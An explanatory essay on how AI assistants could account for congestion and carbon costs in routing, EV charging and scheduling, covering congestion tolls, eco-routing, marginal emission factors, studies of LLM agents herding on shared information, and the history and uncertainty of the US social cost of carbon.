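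Selfish drivers can also undo the improvement. If the same two roads carry twice as many cars, selfish drivers fill the tunnel until it takes an hour, and the rest use the ring road. Whenever the provider moves one of its users out of the tunnel, a selfish driver on the ring road takes her place, so the provider achieves nothing until it guides more than half of all the traffic. The ten-city experiment doesn't show how strong this effect would be in the long term. Drivers with live traffic information could react to clearer roads within the day, but people who drive out of habit had little chance to learn about an improvement that came and went every other morning. A permanent change might therefore help less than the experiment did, and people might also make extra trips because the roads are clearer.

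### Drivers who value time differently

The tunnel calculation values all drivers' time equally, but a toll in dollars affects them differently. A 10-dollar toll is equivalent to half an hour for a driver who values time at 20 dollars an hour, 15 minutes for one who values it at 40, and an hour for one who values it at 10. Colini-Baldeschi and colleagues note that standard marginal-cost pricing therefore can't be used to find the best tolls for such drivers. Cole and colleagues proved in 2003 that suitable tolls still exist when all drivers share one origin and one destination, but setting them requires knowing how the drivers trade time for money.

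Suppose 50 of 100 drivers value their time at 40 dollars an hour and the other 50 at 10. With a ten-dollar toll, the 50 who value their time more take the tunnel and the other 50 take the ring road. The average trip is 45 minutes, the lowest average possible. If 70 drivers instead value their time at 40 dollars an hour, all 70 take the tunnel at the same toll, and the average rises to 47.4 minutes.

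An assistant can avoid this by adding 30 minutes to everyone's tunnel trip instead of ten dollars. In the evenly divided group, about half the drivers of each type would then use the tunnel. The time saved would be worth 625 dollars, compared with 1,000 dollars under the money toll, because the money toll gives every fast trip to someone who values it highly. Pricing in minutes therefore shares the tunnel more evenly but gets less value out of it. As with fuel-efficient routes, a single value for everybody looks like the safer default.

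### When two careful assistants block each other

The toll formula treats traffic as a smooth flow in which one car hardly matters. It can fail when each user takes up a noticeable share of the capacity. Suppose two delivery vans can each use either of two narrow bridges. Crossing takes 2 minutes for a van alone on a bridge and 4 minutes each if they share one. Van A's customer is beside the north bridge and van B's is beside the south bridge, but each van is using the bridge farther from its customer, which adds a detour of 2.5 minutes. Each trip therefore takes 4.5 minutes.

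If van A's assistant ignores van B, it switches to the north bridge and saves half a minute. Van B is then stuck behind van A, so its assistant switches to the south bridge, and both trips end up taking 2 minutes. If van A's assistant prices congestion, it counts its own 4 minutes plus the 2 minutes it adds to van B's trip. The total of 6 minutes is worse than its current 4.5, so van A stays. Van B's assistant makes the same calculation, so neither van moves. Each assistant is right that moving alone would do more harm than good, but both vans would save time if they moved together.

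*Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019) calculates how bad such cases can get when a limited number of equal-sized users share resources whose costs rise linearly with use. Without tolls, selfish choices can lead to a total cost up to 2.5 times the minimum. Marginal-cost tolls raise this worst case to 3 times the minimum. They always keep the best arrangement stable, but they can also make bad ones stable, as they do with the vans. A different toll, calculated only from each resource's own costs, lowers the worst case to about 2.01 times the minimum.

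This problem matters little for commuters because a city has many drivers. Paccagnan and colleagues cite earlier work showing that marginal-cost tolls become optimal as the number of users grows on a fixed network. By analogy, the problem matters more when a few assistants share two loading bays or one meeting room. If one provider runs all of them, it can search for joint moves instead of pricing each move separately.

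### When each car's cleanest route raises total emissions

Congestion also affects how much carbon an assistant should charge for. When one more car joins a road where each of *x* cars emits *e(x)*, total emissions rise by *e(x)* + *x e′(x)*. Eco-routing that minimises each car's own emissions leaves out the second term.

The difference matters in this invented example. A highway trip always takes 45 minutes and emits 3 kg of CO2 per car. A shorter city street takes 30 + 30*x* minutes and emits 1 + 2*x* kg per car when a share *x* of drivers use it. If everyone takes the fastest route, half use each road, all trips take 45 minutes, and the average car emits 2.5 kg. If everyone instead minimises their own emissions, they all end up on the street, where every trip takes an hour and every car emits 3 kg. At the even split, a driver who moves to the street cuts her own emissions from 3 kg to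 2 kg but adds a total of 1 kg to the emissions of the cars already there, so total emissions stay the same.

Cotta Antúnez and Levin (2022) showed in *How Does Eco-Routing Affect Total System Emissions?* that this kind of reversal can occur when some cars minimise their own fuel use and others their own time. When they ran the model on real city networks, emissions rose in some cities and fell in others as more drivers adopted eco-routing, according to the summary in *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth*. In that later study's own simulations of six US cities, eco-routing reduced total emissions, though in some cities it was already an inefficient way to do so. The Minnesota project page, citing the earlier model, says that Google Maps' eco-routing could be making emissions worse.

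The risk from Google's feature is probably smaller than that warning suggests, because Google defaults to the greener route only when it arrives at about the same time as the fastest. In the invented example, a two-minute tolerance would stop drivers from switching to the street once it took 47 minutes. Average emissions would then be 2.51 kg, less than half a per cent above the minimum. The limit on delay is a crude substitute here for pricing emissions from other cars, because the street slows down as eco-routed traffic fills it.

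### AI agents that respond alike

Toll theory assumes that people respond to costs and settle into a stable pattern, but language models may not do so. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 agents built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads once a day for 60 simulated days. Travel time on each road was 20 minutes plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of agents using it, so an even split gave everyone a 60-minute trip. Each agent saw its own travel times for the previous five days and had instructions to consider how others might react to the same information. Ezaki and colleagues varied the daily broadcast and ran each version ten times.

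| Daily broadcast to all agents | Median travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 |
| A tip naming the less crowded road | 64 |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 |

With the warning, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there. When the split was 47 to 3, an agent on the crowded road took 95 minutes and could have cut that to 26 if it had been the only one to switch. Few agents switched, and the pattern was still in place after 100 days. In most of the reasons they gave, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. They avoided the emptier road because they expected everyone else to rush there.

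The effect depended on the model. The same warning added about 3 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 minutes for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting GPT-5.4 mini reason before it answered cut its average under the warning from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. Reasoning did not always prevent crowding, however. The newer GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting, crowded onto one road even without the warning and averaged 92 minutes. Groups of 20 people who played the same game averaged about 62 minutes with or without the warning. Some people consistently followed the tip and others consistently avoided it, which may have kept the roads balanced.

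No toll would have been needed if the agents had taken the faster road. With two identical roads, selfish drivers who respond to travel times split evenly, which is also the best outcome. A correct marginal-cost toll would be the same on both roads, so it wouldn't affect which one drivers chose. The loss therefore came from how the agents reacted to shared information, and a provider can't fix that by choosing a better *p*.

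The experiment tested messages, not prices, so it bears on shared prices only by analogy, but one variation comes close. On day 31 of some runs, the researchers replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times. Between 96% and 100% of the agents then picked the road that had been nearly empty, so the jam moved there. Travel times took several more days to fall to around 70 minutes. A toll that a provider recalculates from yesterday's traffic and sends to every assistant could have the same effect. At a 47-to-3 split, the marginal-cost toll would be about 75 minutes on the crowded road and 5 on the other, and if all the assistants responded to that gap at once, they would move the jam to the other road.

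Booking and scheduling agents could have the same problem. If a clinic charges more for 9 o'clock appointments than for 10 o'clock ones, a thousand assistants built on one model may all move their users to 10 o'clock. People would respond less uniformly, because they differ in how much they care about the hour and some wouldn't check the price. One remedy is to update the price after each booking, so that assistants acting at different times see different prices. Another is to send assistants different information. In groups of 20 agents, the median was 65 minutes when five got the warning and the rest got the travel times, which was better than the 71 minutes when all got the travel times or the 95 when all got the warning.

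Assistants can also choose at random. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents competing for a resource that could serve between one and six of them. When it could serve fewer than about half, overloads were least frequent if each agent tried to use it with a fixed probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents. Agents with identical models that adapted to past rewards did worst, according to Johnson's calculations, because they could all end up acting together. When the resource could serve more than about half, agents with different models that learned from experience did best. The models Johnson tested were tiny and old, so the exact crossover may not carry over to current assistants. But the calculation for the fixed-probability agents doesn't depend on a language model, and it suggests that when slots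 are scarce, it matters more that agents choose independently than that they choose cleverly.

People can benefit from badly coordinated agents, at the expense of the agents' users. Ezaki and colleagues also mixed people and GPT-5.4 mini agents in groups of 20, all of whom received the tip and warning. With 5 agents and 15 people, both averaged about 61 minutes. With 15 agents and 5 people, the people learned to take the road the agents avoided and averaged 44 minutes, while the agents averaged 80. If those agents had been driving real users to work, each user would have lost an average of 36 minutes a day compared with people who chose their own routes.

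## The emissions caused by charging an electric car

Suppose a driver plugs in her electric car at 3 pm and needs it at 7 the next morning. The battery needs 7 kWh, which takes an hour on a 7 kW home charger, so her assistant can choose almost any hour in between. To apply a carbon price, the assistant needs the number of kilograms of CO2 each choice would add, but nobody can trace the emissions from power plants to her car.

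### Average and marginal emission factors

An emission factor is the emissions attributed to one unit of activity, here a kilowatt-hour. The average emission factor is a grid's total emissions *E* divided by its total generation *G*. The marginal emission factor is the change in emissions from one more kilowatt-hour of demand:

$$\text{average} = \frac{E}{G} \qquad\qquad \text{marginal} = \frac{\Delta E}{\Delta G}$$

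The two differ because grid operators generally run the cheapest plants first, and only a plant with spare capacity can raise its output when a car starts charging. As an invented example, suppose a grid has solar panels, 3,000 MW of coal plants and 6,000 MW of gas plants. The coal plants are cheaper to run than the gas plants, but they emit 1.0 kg of CO2 per kWh, compared with 0.4 kg for gas.

| Hour | Solar (MW) | Coal (MW) | Gas (MW) | Average factor (kg/kWh) | Marginal factor (kg/kWh) |
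|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 pm | 7,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| 6 pm | 3,000 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 0.46 | 0.4 |
| 10 pm | 0 | 3,000 | 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.4 |
| 2 am | 0 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 0.76 | 0.4 |

At 3 pm most of the power is solar, but the panels are already producing all they can, so a coal plant supplies the car. At 2 am the coal plants are running at full capacity, so a gas plant supplies the car. Charging emits 1.6 kg at 3 pm and 5.3 kg at 2 am when calculated with the average factor, but it actually adds 7 kg at 3 pm and 2.8 kg at 2 am.

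At a carbon price of 190 dollars a tonne, the penalty for charging is 72 cents lower at 3 pm than at 2 am if it is calculated with the average emissions factor, but 80 cents lower at 2 am if it is calculated with the marginal factor. If an assistant uses the wrong factor, raising the carbon price would only strengthen its preference for the wrong hour.

On a sunnier day, the afternoon could be the better choice. If the panels could produce 10,000 MW at 3 pm, the operator would have to curtail (switch off) 1,000 MW. The car would then run on otherwise wasted power, so the marginal factor would be zero. Gupta, Vreeland and colleagues (2025), in *The Untapped Potential of Smart Charging*, report that California's marginal rate can swing from about zero during solar curtailment to about 400 grams per kWh when a gas plant responds. At 190 dollars a tonne, that difference is worth 7.6 cents per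 kWh, enough to matter next to many electricity tariffs.

### How analysts estimate the marginal rate

The rates in the table are short-run marginal rates, which hold the set of power plants fixed. Analysts often estimate them by regression. In the version that Panico, Burlinson and Grossi (2026), in *State-dependent marginal emission factors with autoregressive components*, trace to earlier US work, emissions in each hour depend on generation:

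$$E_t = \alpha + \beta\, G_t + \varepsilon_t$$

The slope *β* is the estimated marginal factor. Another version uses changes from one hour to the next. For Great Britain's grid from 2002 to 2009, it gave a marginal factor of about 690 grams per kWh, compared with an average factor of 510.

Regressions give wrong estimates when something else changes along with demand. WattTime's *Marginal Emissions Modeling* (2022) gives the example of spring mornings in California, when demand and solar output often rise together even though the rise in demand doesn't cause the rise in solar output. WattTime, a nonprofit that supplies marginal emissions signals for smart devices, reduces this problem by sorting hours into bins with similar grid conditions and running a regression within each bin.

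A single slope can also be wrong for every hour. A straight line fitted to emissions and fossil generation in the table's four hours has a slope of 0.5 kg per kWh, but the true marginal factor is 1.0 in one hour and 0.4 in the other three. Panico and colleagues found a similar problem in hourly US data from 2019 to 2025. Their model lets the grid switch between a state in which gas plants meet extra demand and one in which coal plants do. Linear models average the two states together.

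Dispatch models simulate which plants an operator would run, so researchers can use them to rerun the same hour with slightly more demand. *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids* (2025) found that, in large grid simulations, marginal emission rates for individual locations predicted the emission cuts from moving data-centre load with over 85% accuracy. But the rate for a tiny change in demand may not hold for a larger one. WattTime stopped using rates from operators' marginal units partly because some were negative and others exceeded those of any plant on the grid.

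WattTime's signal combines several estimates. Regressions identify which fossil fuels and imports respond to demand and how much CO2 each fuel emits at the margin. A separate model estimates when extra demand would use curtailed renewable power. Another model forecasts the signal, which a charging assistant needs to compare the current hour with later ones.

Nobody can observe a marginal rate directly, because the same hour can't happen both with and without the extra demand. Natural experiments help a little. For example, viewers of a British football match switch on their kettles at half-time, which raises demand at a moment unrelated to conditions on the grid. But there are too few such events to check every hour and region.

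The disagreements can be large. Lavalley, in *The challenges of validating marginal signals*, compared three data sources for the PJM grid in the eastern US on 1 January 2024. Moving a megawatt-hour of demand from 3 am to 5 pm would have saved 460 kg of CO2 according to PJM, added 185 kg according to the company Singularity, and made almost no difference according to WattTime. Lavalley's employer, Electricity Maps, sells carbon data and favours average factors, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the gap is still a problem for an assistant.

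An assistant that gave the three sources equal weight would expect to save about 92 kg per megawatt-hour. For a 7 kWh charge, that is worth 12 cents at 190 dollars a tonne, compared with 61 cents if it used PJM's estimate alone. Averaging the estimates seems better than using the average emissions factor, which is easier to check but doesn't measure the emissions caused by charging. VERACI-T (2025), a working group on marginal data, is developing standard tests that could eventually justify unequal weights.

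### What smart charging could save

Gupta and colleagues, who work at the carmaker Rivian, estimated the savings from rescheduling more than 432,900 home charging sessions by 5,195 Rivian cars in 2023. Cars stayed plugged in for about twice as long as they needed to charge, and 72% of home charging began as soon as the driver plugged in. The researchers simulated a new schedule for each session, first to minimise the driver's bill and then, among equally cheap hours, to minimise emissions according to WattTime's data.

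| Average reduction in emissions | Time-of-use tariff | Flat tariff |
|---|---|---|
| Charging only while the car was actually plugged in | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Charging at any time that day | 10.1% | 15.3% |

The average reductions were much lower than the "as much as 28%" mentioned in the abstract. With existing plug-in times, the mean saving was 64 kg of CO2 per car, worth about 12 dollars at 190 dollars a tonne. Drivers on time-of-use tariffs could save about 140 dollars a year on their bills, partly by switching to a tariff for electric cars. The schedules assumed perfect knowledge of future marginal rates. The study also used the same WattTime data to choose the hours and to score the results, so it couldn't detect errors in that data. For both reasons, real savings would probably be smaller.

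Minimising the bill first and using emissions only to break ties is equivalent to setting an internal carbon price just above zero. This matters where cheap power is dirty. In parts of the Midwest, cheap night-time charging can increase emissions, and Ameren Illinois customers could cut theirs by only 1.5% when cost came first. Customers of Public Service Company of Colorado, whose flat tariff left only emissions to minimise, could cut theirs by 17.4%. *Dynamic Smart Charging Through Integrated Agent-based Simulation and Optimization Modeling* (2026) also found that the environmental gains from smart charging depend on whether cheap hours coincide with cleaner ones. An assistant with a higher carbon price would sometimes charge the car at a more expensive hour to reduce emissions, which none of Gupta and colleagues' schedules for time-of-use customers would do.

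AI systems can also shift their own electricity use. In *Routing LLM Inference to the Cleanest Grid in Real Time*, Bernhard and Yardimci (2026) used WattTime's signal to steer language-model requests between data centres in Arizona and Virginia. Over 48 hours, their strongest setting cut estimated emissions by 1.45% compared with the normal router, while the slowest 5% of responses took at least 20.9 seconds instead of 18.7. In a simulated year across 19 US regions, the cut was 23% to 51%, depending on the routing policy and how they treated curtailed power. The simulation used historical rates instead of forecasts, so these figures are upper bounds.

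Another of their tests shows that normalising a signal can reverse which of two regions ranks as cleaner. WattTime also publishes an index that ranks a region's current marginal emissions rate against that region's own range. Dallas can rank as dirtier than Atlanta even when its actual rate is lower, because Dallas's rate is often well below its current level and Atlanta's rarely is. A router that followed the index could therefore send requests to the dirtier grid. To choose between places, or to apply a price per tonne, an assistant needs the actual rate in kilograms.

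### Attributing emissions and estimating consequences

Average factors suit a different task, dividing up emissions that have already happened. At 3 pm in the invented grid, the plants emit 2,000 tonnes in an hour. Applying the average factor to every user's electricity gives that total, while applying the marginal factor would give 9,000 tonnes. Accountants call the approach that uses average factors attributional. A consequential method estimates how total emissions would change if someone acted differently.

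The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, whose corporate emissions accounting standards are widely used, has been consulting on both approaches. Its rules for purchased electricity, known as Scope 2, require companies to report one figure based on the grid's average emissions and, where contracts allow, another based on the power they have bought. The main consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026 and drew nearly 1,100 responses, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026). The proposal kept the attributional framework but would have required large companies to match clean-power contracts to their consumption hour by hour. That requirement got little support. Respondents also disagreed about whether moving electricity use to lower-emission periods actually reduces emissions.

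A parallel consultation on consequential methods drew 185 responses. GHG Protocol's *Consequential Electricity Sector Emissions Impacts* (2026) reports that 63% of the 133 people who answered the question rejected a proposed formula that estimated the impact of electricity projects by multiplying electricity by marginal rates. Many objected to the amount of data it required, and others to its counting the emissions avoided by clean-power projects but not those caused by consumption. A few doubted that marginal plants exist. Rejecting the formula did not mean endorsing average factors. After the feedback, the organisation's standards board asked for more work on several versions of the contract-based method. Argus Media's *GHG Protocol faces pushback on scope 2 reforms* (2026) reported that a second consultation would follow later in the year, with a new standard expected in 2027.

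A penalty term needs a consequential estimate, because *h(a)* is the harm that an action adds. An assistant can still use the average factor to tell the driver her car's share of last year's emissions, but it shouldn't use that figure to choose tonight's charging hour. WattTime's *Measuring the Carbon Impact of Battery Energy Storage Systems* estimates that running a battery to shrink a company's hourly Scope 2 footprint would have raised actual emissions by 3,509 tonnes. WattTime promotes marginal data, so it isn't neutral, but the invented grid shows how this can happen.

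In *Can Carbon-Aware Electric Load Shifting Reduce Emissions?*, Jiang, Huber and colleagues (2025) modelled a market in which electricity users apply a penalty based on the average factor. They solved for an equilibrium, where no user, generator or grid owner would gain by changing its own decision.

In a small example with three generators and a carbon price of $20 a ton, users cut demand most when each megawatt-hour they gave up reduced emissions least. When the cheapest generator was the dirtiest, the average factor was high and users cut demand by 33%. Emissions fell by only 21%, or about half a ton per megawatt-hour given up, because the generators that reduced output were the cleaner ones. When the cheapest generator was the cleanest, users cut demand by less than 3%, although each megawatt-hour they gave up reduced emissions by a ton.

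In a larger test system with 158 generators, carbon prices of 10 to 40 dollars a ton changed nothing. At 80 to 100 dollars, generation fell by 4.6% and emissions fell by 10.7%, from 3,001.8 to 2,680.8 tons. Each megawatt-hour avoided cut emissions by about 0.82 tons, but users based their penalty on an average factor of only about a third of a ton. The users in this model respond by consuming less, whereas a car can charge later, so the study is stronger evidence against using average factors than against shifting load.

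### When millions of cars follow one signal

A marginal rate applies to a small change in demand, but a popular assistant can cause a large one. WattTime wrote in 2022 that its model best suited a total shift of around 500 MW on a large regional grid. About 71,000 cars charging at once at 7 kW each would draw that much.

Suppose the invented grid has 1,000 MW of surplus solar power at 3 pm, so the marginal emissions rate is zero, and a provider schedules 500,000 cars to charge then. The cars draw 3,500 MW. The surplus covers 1,000 MW and coal plants supply the rest, emitting 2,500 tonnes of CO2. That is 0.71 kg per kWh, compared with 0.4 if all the cars had charged at 2 am. The provider should schedule about 143,000 cars for the afternoon and the rest for the night, which would reduce emissions to 1,000 tonnes. It could do this by recalculating the rate as it books each group of cars.

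An outdated signal caused a milder version of this problem in Jiang and colleagues' larger test. At carbon prices of 50 to 80 dollars a ton, users cut their demand too far when they acted on the average emissions factor from before anyone had responded. Once the factor fell, some would have preferred to use more power.

Over several years, a charging habit can also affect which power plants companies build. The long-run marginal emission factor is the change in emissions from one more unit of electricity demand once plants, batteries and power lines have adjusted. Bhandarkar, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Are EVs Cleaner Than We Think?*, estimated it with a model of the western US grid around 2030 that calculates both what to build and what to run. They started with 15.6 million electric cars and added 780,000 (5%).

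| Emission factor | Western US result (kg/kWh) |
|---|---|
| Short-run marginal | 0.51 |
| Long-run marginal | 0.17 |
| Average | 0.13 |

The long-run factor was lower because the extra demand led to new solar, wind and batteries. In Colorado it was negative because the new wind and solar displaced more coal and gas generation than the cars added. The average factor was close to the long-run factor for the region as a whole, but Bhandarkar and colleagues call this largely a coincidence. The two roughly matched in only two of the eleven zones.

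At 190 dollars a tonne, the short-run factor adds 9.7 cents to the cost of a kilowatt-hour and the long-run factor adds 3.2. Choosing the wrong factor has the same effect as a threefold error in the carbon price. This matters most when an assistant helps someone decide whether to buy an electric car or whether to take an extra trip. If the car will charge anyway, only the differences in emissions between hours matter.

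The study also tested using short-run rates to decide when cars charge. The researchers calculated the rates in two ways and gave the cars either 8 or 24 hours of flexibility, then modeled which new plants would be built in response to the resulting schedules. Compared with charging at the lowest cost to the power system, three of the four schedules raised emissions by 1,100 to 1,700 tons per 1,000 cars, and the fourth cut them by 3,500 tons.

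Under one of the two methods, short-run emission rates were often high at midday because coal and gas plants had to keep running to be ready for the evening peak. The signal therefore moved some charging away from midday, and as a result the model built less solar and more gas. When cars had 24 hours of flexibility and charged at the lowest system cost, they charged when solar power was abundant, which encouraged more solar, and their long-run emissions were close to zero.

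These results depend on assumptions about construction costs, government policy and how well investors anticipate demand, and Bhandarkar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can observe the true long-run effect. The results also do not show that an assistant should simply minimise the driver's bill, because the cars in the model responded to the power system's costs. Household tariffs can make electricity cheap when its generation is most polluting, as Gupta and colleagues found. In regions with a capped permit market, the effect of avoiding a tonne of emissions also depends on whether someone else uses the freed permit.

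One car's charge tonight won't affect which power plants get built, so the short-run rate is a reasonable basis for an assistant with few users. A provider with millions of users is choosing a rule that may run for years, so it should estimate the effect of the whole rule. Some respondents to GHG Protocol's consultation suggested relying mostly on short-run rates when a project begins and gradually giving more weight to the effect on new plants. A provider could treat a charging rule the same way.

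A large provider could also measure the short-run effect. WattTime regards randomised trials as the best test of short-run emissions rates, but running one requires control of many devices. A provider with a few hundred thousand cars could randomly vary when they charge and compare the emissions of nearby power plants, much as Google alternated its routing algorithm from day to day. The provider couldn't test the long-run effect this way, because power companies take years to respond and each region has only one grid.

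## The US social cost of carbon and the uncertainty in its value

An assistant needs a price for CO2 as well as an estimate of how many kilograms an action adds. The routing and charging examples use the US Environmental Protection Agency's estimate of 190 dollars for a tonne emitted in 2020. Other recent estimates range from about 50 dollars to more than 1,200. The US government's figure fell from about 43 dollars to single digits and then rose to 190, and since 2025 most federal agencies have had no figure.

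### From one tonne of CO2 to a dollar figure

Economists estimate the social cost of carbon with integrated assessment models, which combine simplified versions of the climate and the world economy. They run a model once with forecast emissions and again with a small pulse of CO2 added, then divide the additional damage by the number of tonnes in the pulse.

Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2*, did this in four steps with a model called GIVE. They began with forecasts of population, income and emissions up to the year 2300, which they built from statistical models and surveys of experts. A climate model converted the emissions into temperatures and sea levels. Damage functions then converted those changes into dollar losses, by sector and by country or region. Finally, they discounted the losses to a present value:

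$$\text{SCC} = \sum_t d_t \, \Delta D_t$$

Here *ΔD_t* is the extra damage in year *t* from one more tonne, and *d_t* is the value today of a dollar in that year.

A damage function for heat deaths, for example, multiplies a country's normal number of deaths by the rise in temperature and by the estimated change in that region's death rate per degree. It then multiplies the extra deaths by the value of a statistical life, which is $10.05 million for the US in 2020 and changes in proportion to income elsewhere. A death in a country with a tenth of US income therefore counts for about $1 million, unless the analyst adds equity weights.

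| Sector | Mean damage (dollars a tonne) | 5%–95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths from temperature | 90 | 39 to 165 |
| Agriculture | 84 | −23 to 263 |
| Heating and cooling buildings | 9 | 4 to 15 |
| Coasts | 2 | 0 to 4 |
| Total | 185 | 44 to 413 |

The ranges come from 10,000 runs with different assumptions about growth, climate and damage. Agriculture has the widest range because warmth and CO2 help some crops. The coastal figure is small partly because, in the model, people on every stretch of coast foresee the rising sea and choose the cheapest way to adapt. Rennert and colleagues left out conflict, migration, lost biodiversity and lower productivity at work, and they expect a fuller count to raise the total.

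The EPA's *Report on the Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2023) averaged the results of three damage models, including GIVE, and used the same growth forecasts and climate model for all three. The EPA's estimate of 190 dollars is close to Rennert and colleagues' 185, but this is weaker confirmation than it would be if the two estimates were independent.

### The force of the discount rate

At a constant discount rate *r*, damage of *D* dollars in *t* years is worth *D*/(1 + *r*)^*t* today. A thousand dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about 138 dollars today at 2%, 52 dollars at 3% and 8 dollars at 5%. Because a tonne of CO2 causes damage for centuries, a small change in the rate greatly changes the total, as Rennert and colleagues' results show.

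| Near-term discount rate | 1,000 dollars in 100 years, at a constant rate | Mean social cost of carbon (dollars a tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 226 | 308 |
| 2% | 138 | 185 |
| 2.5% | 85 | 118 |
| 3% | 52 | 80 |

Resources for the Future, the research institute that led the GIVE project, compared its estimate with the 44 dollars from DICE, an older, widely used model. New forecasts, climate modelling and discounting methods added 15 dollars, and new damage functions added 21. Lowering the discount rate from 3% to 2% added the remaining 105.

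The GIVE team didn't use a constant rate. They used a formula named after the economist Frank Ramsey:

$$r = \rho + \eta\, g$$

The term *ρ* is pure impatience, the discount on a future loss just because it comes later. The growth rate of consumption per person is *g*, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Rennert and colleagues set *ρ* at 0.2% and *η* at 1.24, so consumption growth of 1.45% a year gives a discount rate of 2%.

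Uncertainty about growth lowers the effective discount rate. Suppose growth is equally likely to be 0.5% or 2.4% a year, which averages 1.45%. In the slow-growth future the discount rate is 0.82%, and a thousand dollars of damage in 100 years is worth about 440 dollars today. In the fast-growth future it is worth about 44. The average of these values is about 240 dollars, the same as with a constant discount rate of 1.4%. In GIVE, damage tends to be larger in dollars when people are richer, which partly offsets this effect.

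The main argument for a higher rate is that the money could earn more elsewhere. *Social Cost of Carbon* (Gae and Dayaratna, 2025), a critique for the conservative Heritage Foundation, favours 7%, the long-run real return on the New York Stock Exchange. It argues that too low a rate harms future generations by diverting money from better investments. At 7%, the thousand dollars of damage is worth about 1 dollar.

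That argument is somewhat persuasive for a government choosing between a seawall and a research programme, but less so for an assistant. A user who saves 20 dollars by choosing a dirtier option will probably spend the money instead of investing it for the people the CO2 will harm. Stock returns also include a reward for bearing risk, so they are a poor guide to how much to discount for time alone. Resources for the Future defends a 2% discount rate on the grounds that the official 3% was based on market interest rates from nearly two decades earlier, which had since fallen.

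### Official US figures since 2010

The EPA began pricing CO2 in its analyses of regulations after a 2008 court ruling. The next year, the Obama administration set up an interagency working group to give all agencies one set of estimates. The figures in this table are in different years' dollars.

| Period | Dollars a tonne | Damage counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, second term | about 43 | Worldwide | 3% |
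| Trump, first term | 1 to 8 | United States only | 7% and 3% |
| Biden, from 2021 | 51 | Worldwide | 3% |
| EPA under Biden, 2023 | 190 | Worldwide | 2% at first, then declining |
| Trump, from 2025 | None for most uses | | |

An assistant that copied the official number would have cut its carbon price by more than 80% after the 2016 election, although nobody had found that a tonne of CO2 did less harm. The Trump administration used similar models but counted only harm within the United States and gave less weight to future harm. The Biden administration's initial figure of $51 per tonne was the Obama administration's $43 adjusted for inflation. The EPA's later increase to $190 reflected new research, but much of the increase came from a lower discount rate.

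The Congressional Research Service's *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases* (2025) sets out the arguments over whether to count damage worldwide or only in the US. Supporters of a worldwide figure argue that harm abroad affects Americans too, and that other countries may cut their emissions if the US does. Opponents think that US agencies should weigh effects on the US, and they doubt that other countries will fully reciprocate. Official guidance from 2003 told agencies to focus on domestic effects and to use discount rates of 3% and 7%. *Large-Scale Carbon Removal Will Create Public Health, Economic, and Climate Trade-Offs* lists US-only values of 31 to 85 dollars for 2030 at a 2% discount rate, so counting only US damage doesn't by itself reduce the value to single digits.

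For an assistant, the worldwide figure seems clearly better. The argument for a domestic figure rests on a government's duty to its own citizens, and a company with users in a hundred countries has no such duty. A company that used domestic figures would also have to value the same tonne differently for a Canadian user and an American one.

In January 2025 President Trump disbanded the working group for the second time and withdrew its estimates. In May Jeffrey Clark, then the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, issued memo M-25-27, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154* (2025). He told agencies to consider greenhouse gases only where a statute plainly requires it, and then as little as the law allows. He said agencies that must count tonnes should still not convert them to dollars, and he expected the cases that need a dollar figure to be "few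 to none".

Clark's main reason was that the uncertainties are too great, so dollar estimates would mislead the public when agencies set them beside more certain costs. His list includes future growth, population, technology, discount rates, and whether emissions are changing the climate at all. Gae and Dayaratna also want agencies to stop using the metric, but they accept the scientific consensus that emissions are changing the climate. Their stronger evidence is how much the estimate from one of the EPA's three models changes when they change its inputs. At a 2% discount rate, the model's mean estimate for a tonne emitted in 2030 is $233. Counting damages only to 2150 instead of 2300 lowers it to $81. Separately, using two lower estimates of how strongly CO2 warms the planet lowers it to $97 and $18.

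These tests show that the number is fragile, but they all lower it. Stopping in 2150 sets later damage to zero, which doesn't remove the uncertainty about it. Leaving carbon out of an assistant's penalty term would likewise set *p* to zero, which is below the 5%–95% range of Rennert and colleagues' estimates. The EPA's defenders have a similar problem, because its models count the harms they omit as zero. Still, the economist Maureen Cropper, one of the reviewers in the EPA's *Peer Reviewer Comments by Charge Questions* (2023), called the report a "huge advance".

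Clark also objected that Congress never authorised the calculation, but that limits agencies, not companies. Some states still use the figure, and the Virginia governor's new energy plan refers to it, according to *What exactly is the "social cost" of carbon emissions?* (Pope, 2026). A provider that wants to follow "the official number" therefore has to choose whose number to use. It would do better to copy a method and publish the discount rate, the damage models and the set of people it counts, so that users can see which of these changed when the price changes.

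### Why recent estimates differ

The estimates in Barrage and Nordhaus (2024), *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon*, are near the low end. Their updated version of DICE gives $66 a tonne if current policies continue and $50 if the world follows the path that best balances costs and benefits. The estimate is lower on that path because an extra tonne does less damage in a cooler world. The Pigouvian price in their model is $50, while $66 is the marginal damage from an assistant's emissions if everyone else carries on as before. Their discount rate is well above 2%, which explains much of the gap with the EPA's estimate.

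Moore, Drupp and colleagues (2024), in *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon*, collected 1,823 estimates from 147 studies. The mean was 132 dollars and the median 39, because a few very high estimates pull up the mean. They surveyed the researchers behind the studies, most of whom thought the published figures were too low. These researchers favoured models with features that few studies include, such as tipping points and lasting damage to economic growth. Published studies used an average discount rate of 3.4%, while an earlier survey of economists had found an average of 2.3%.

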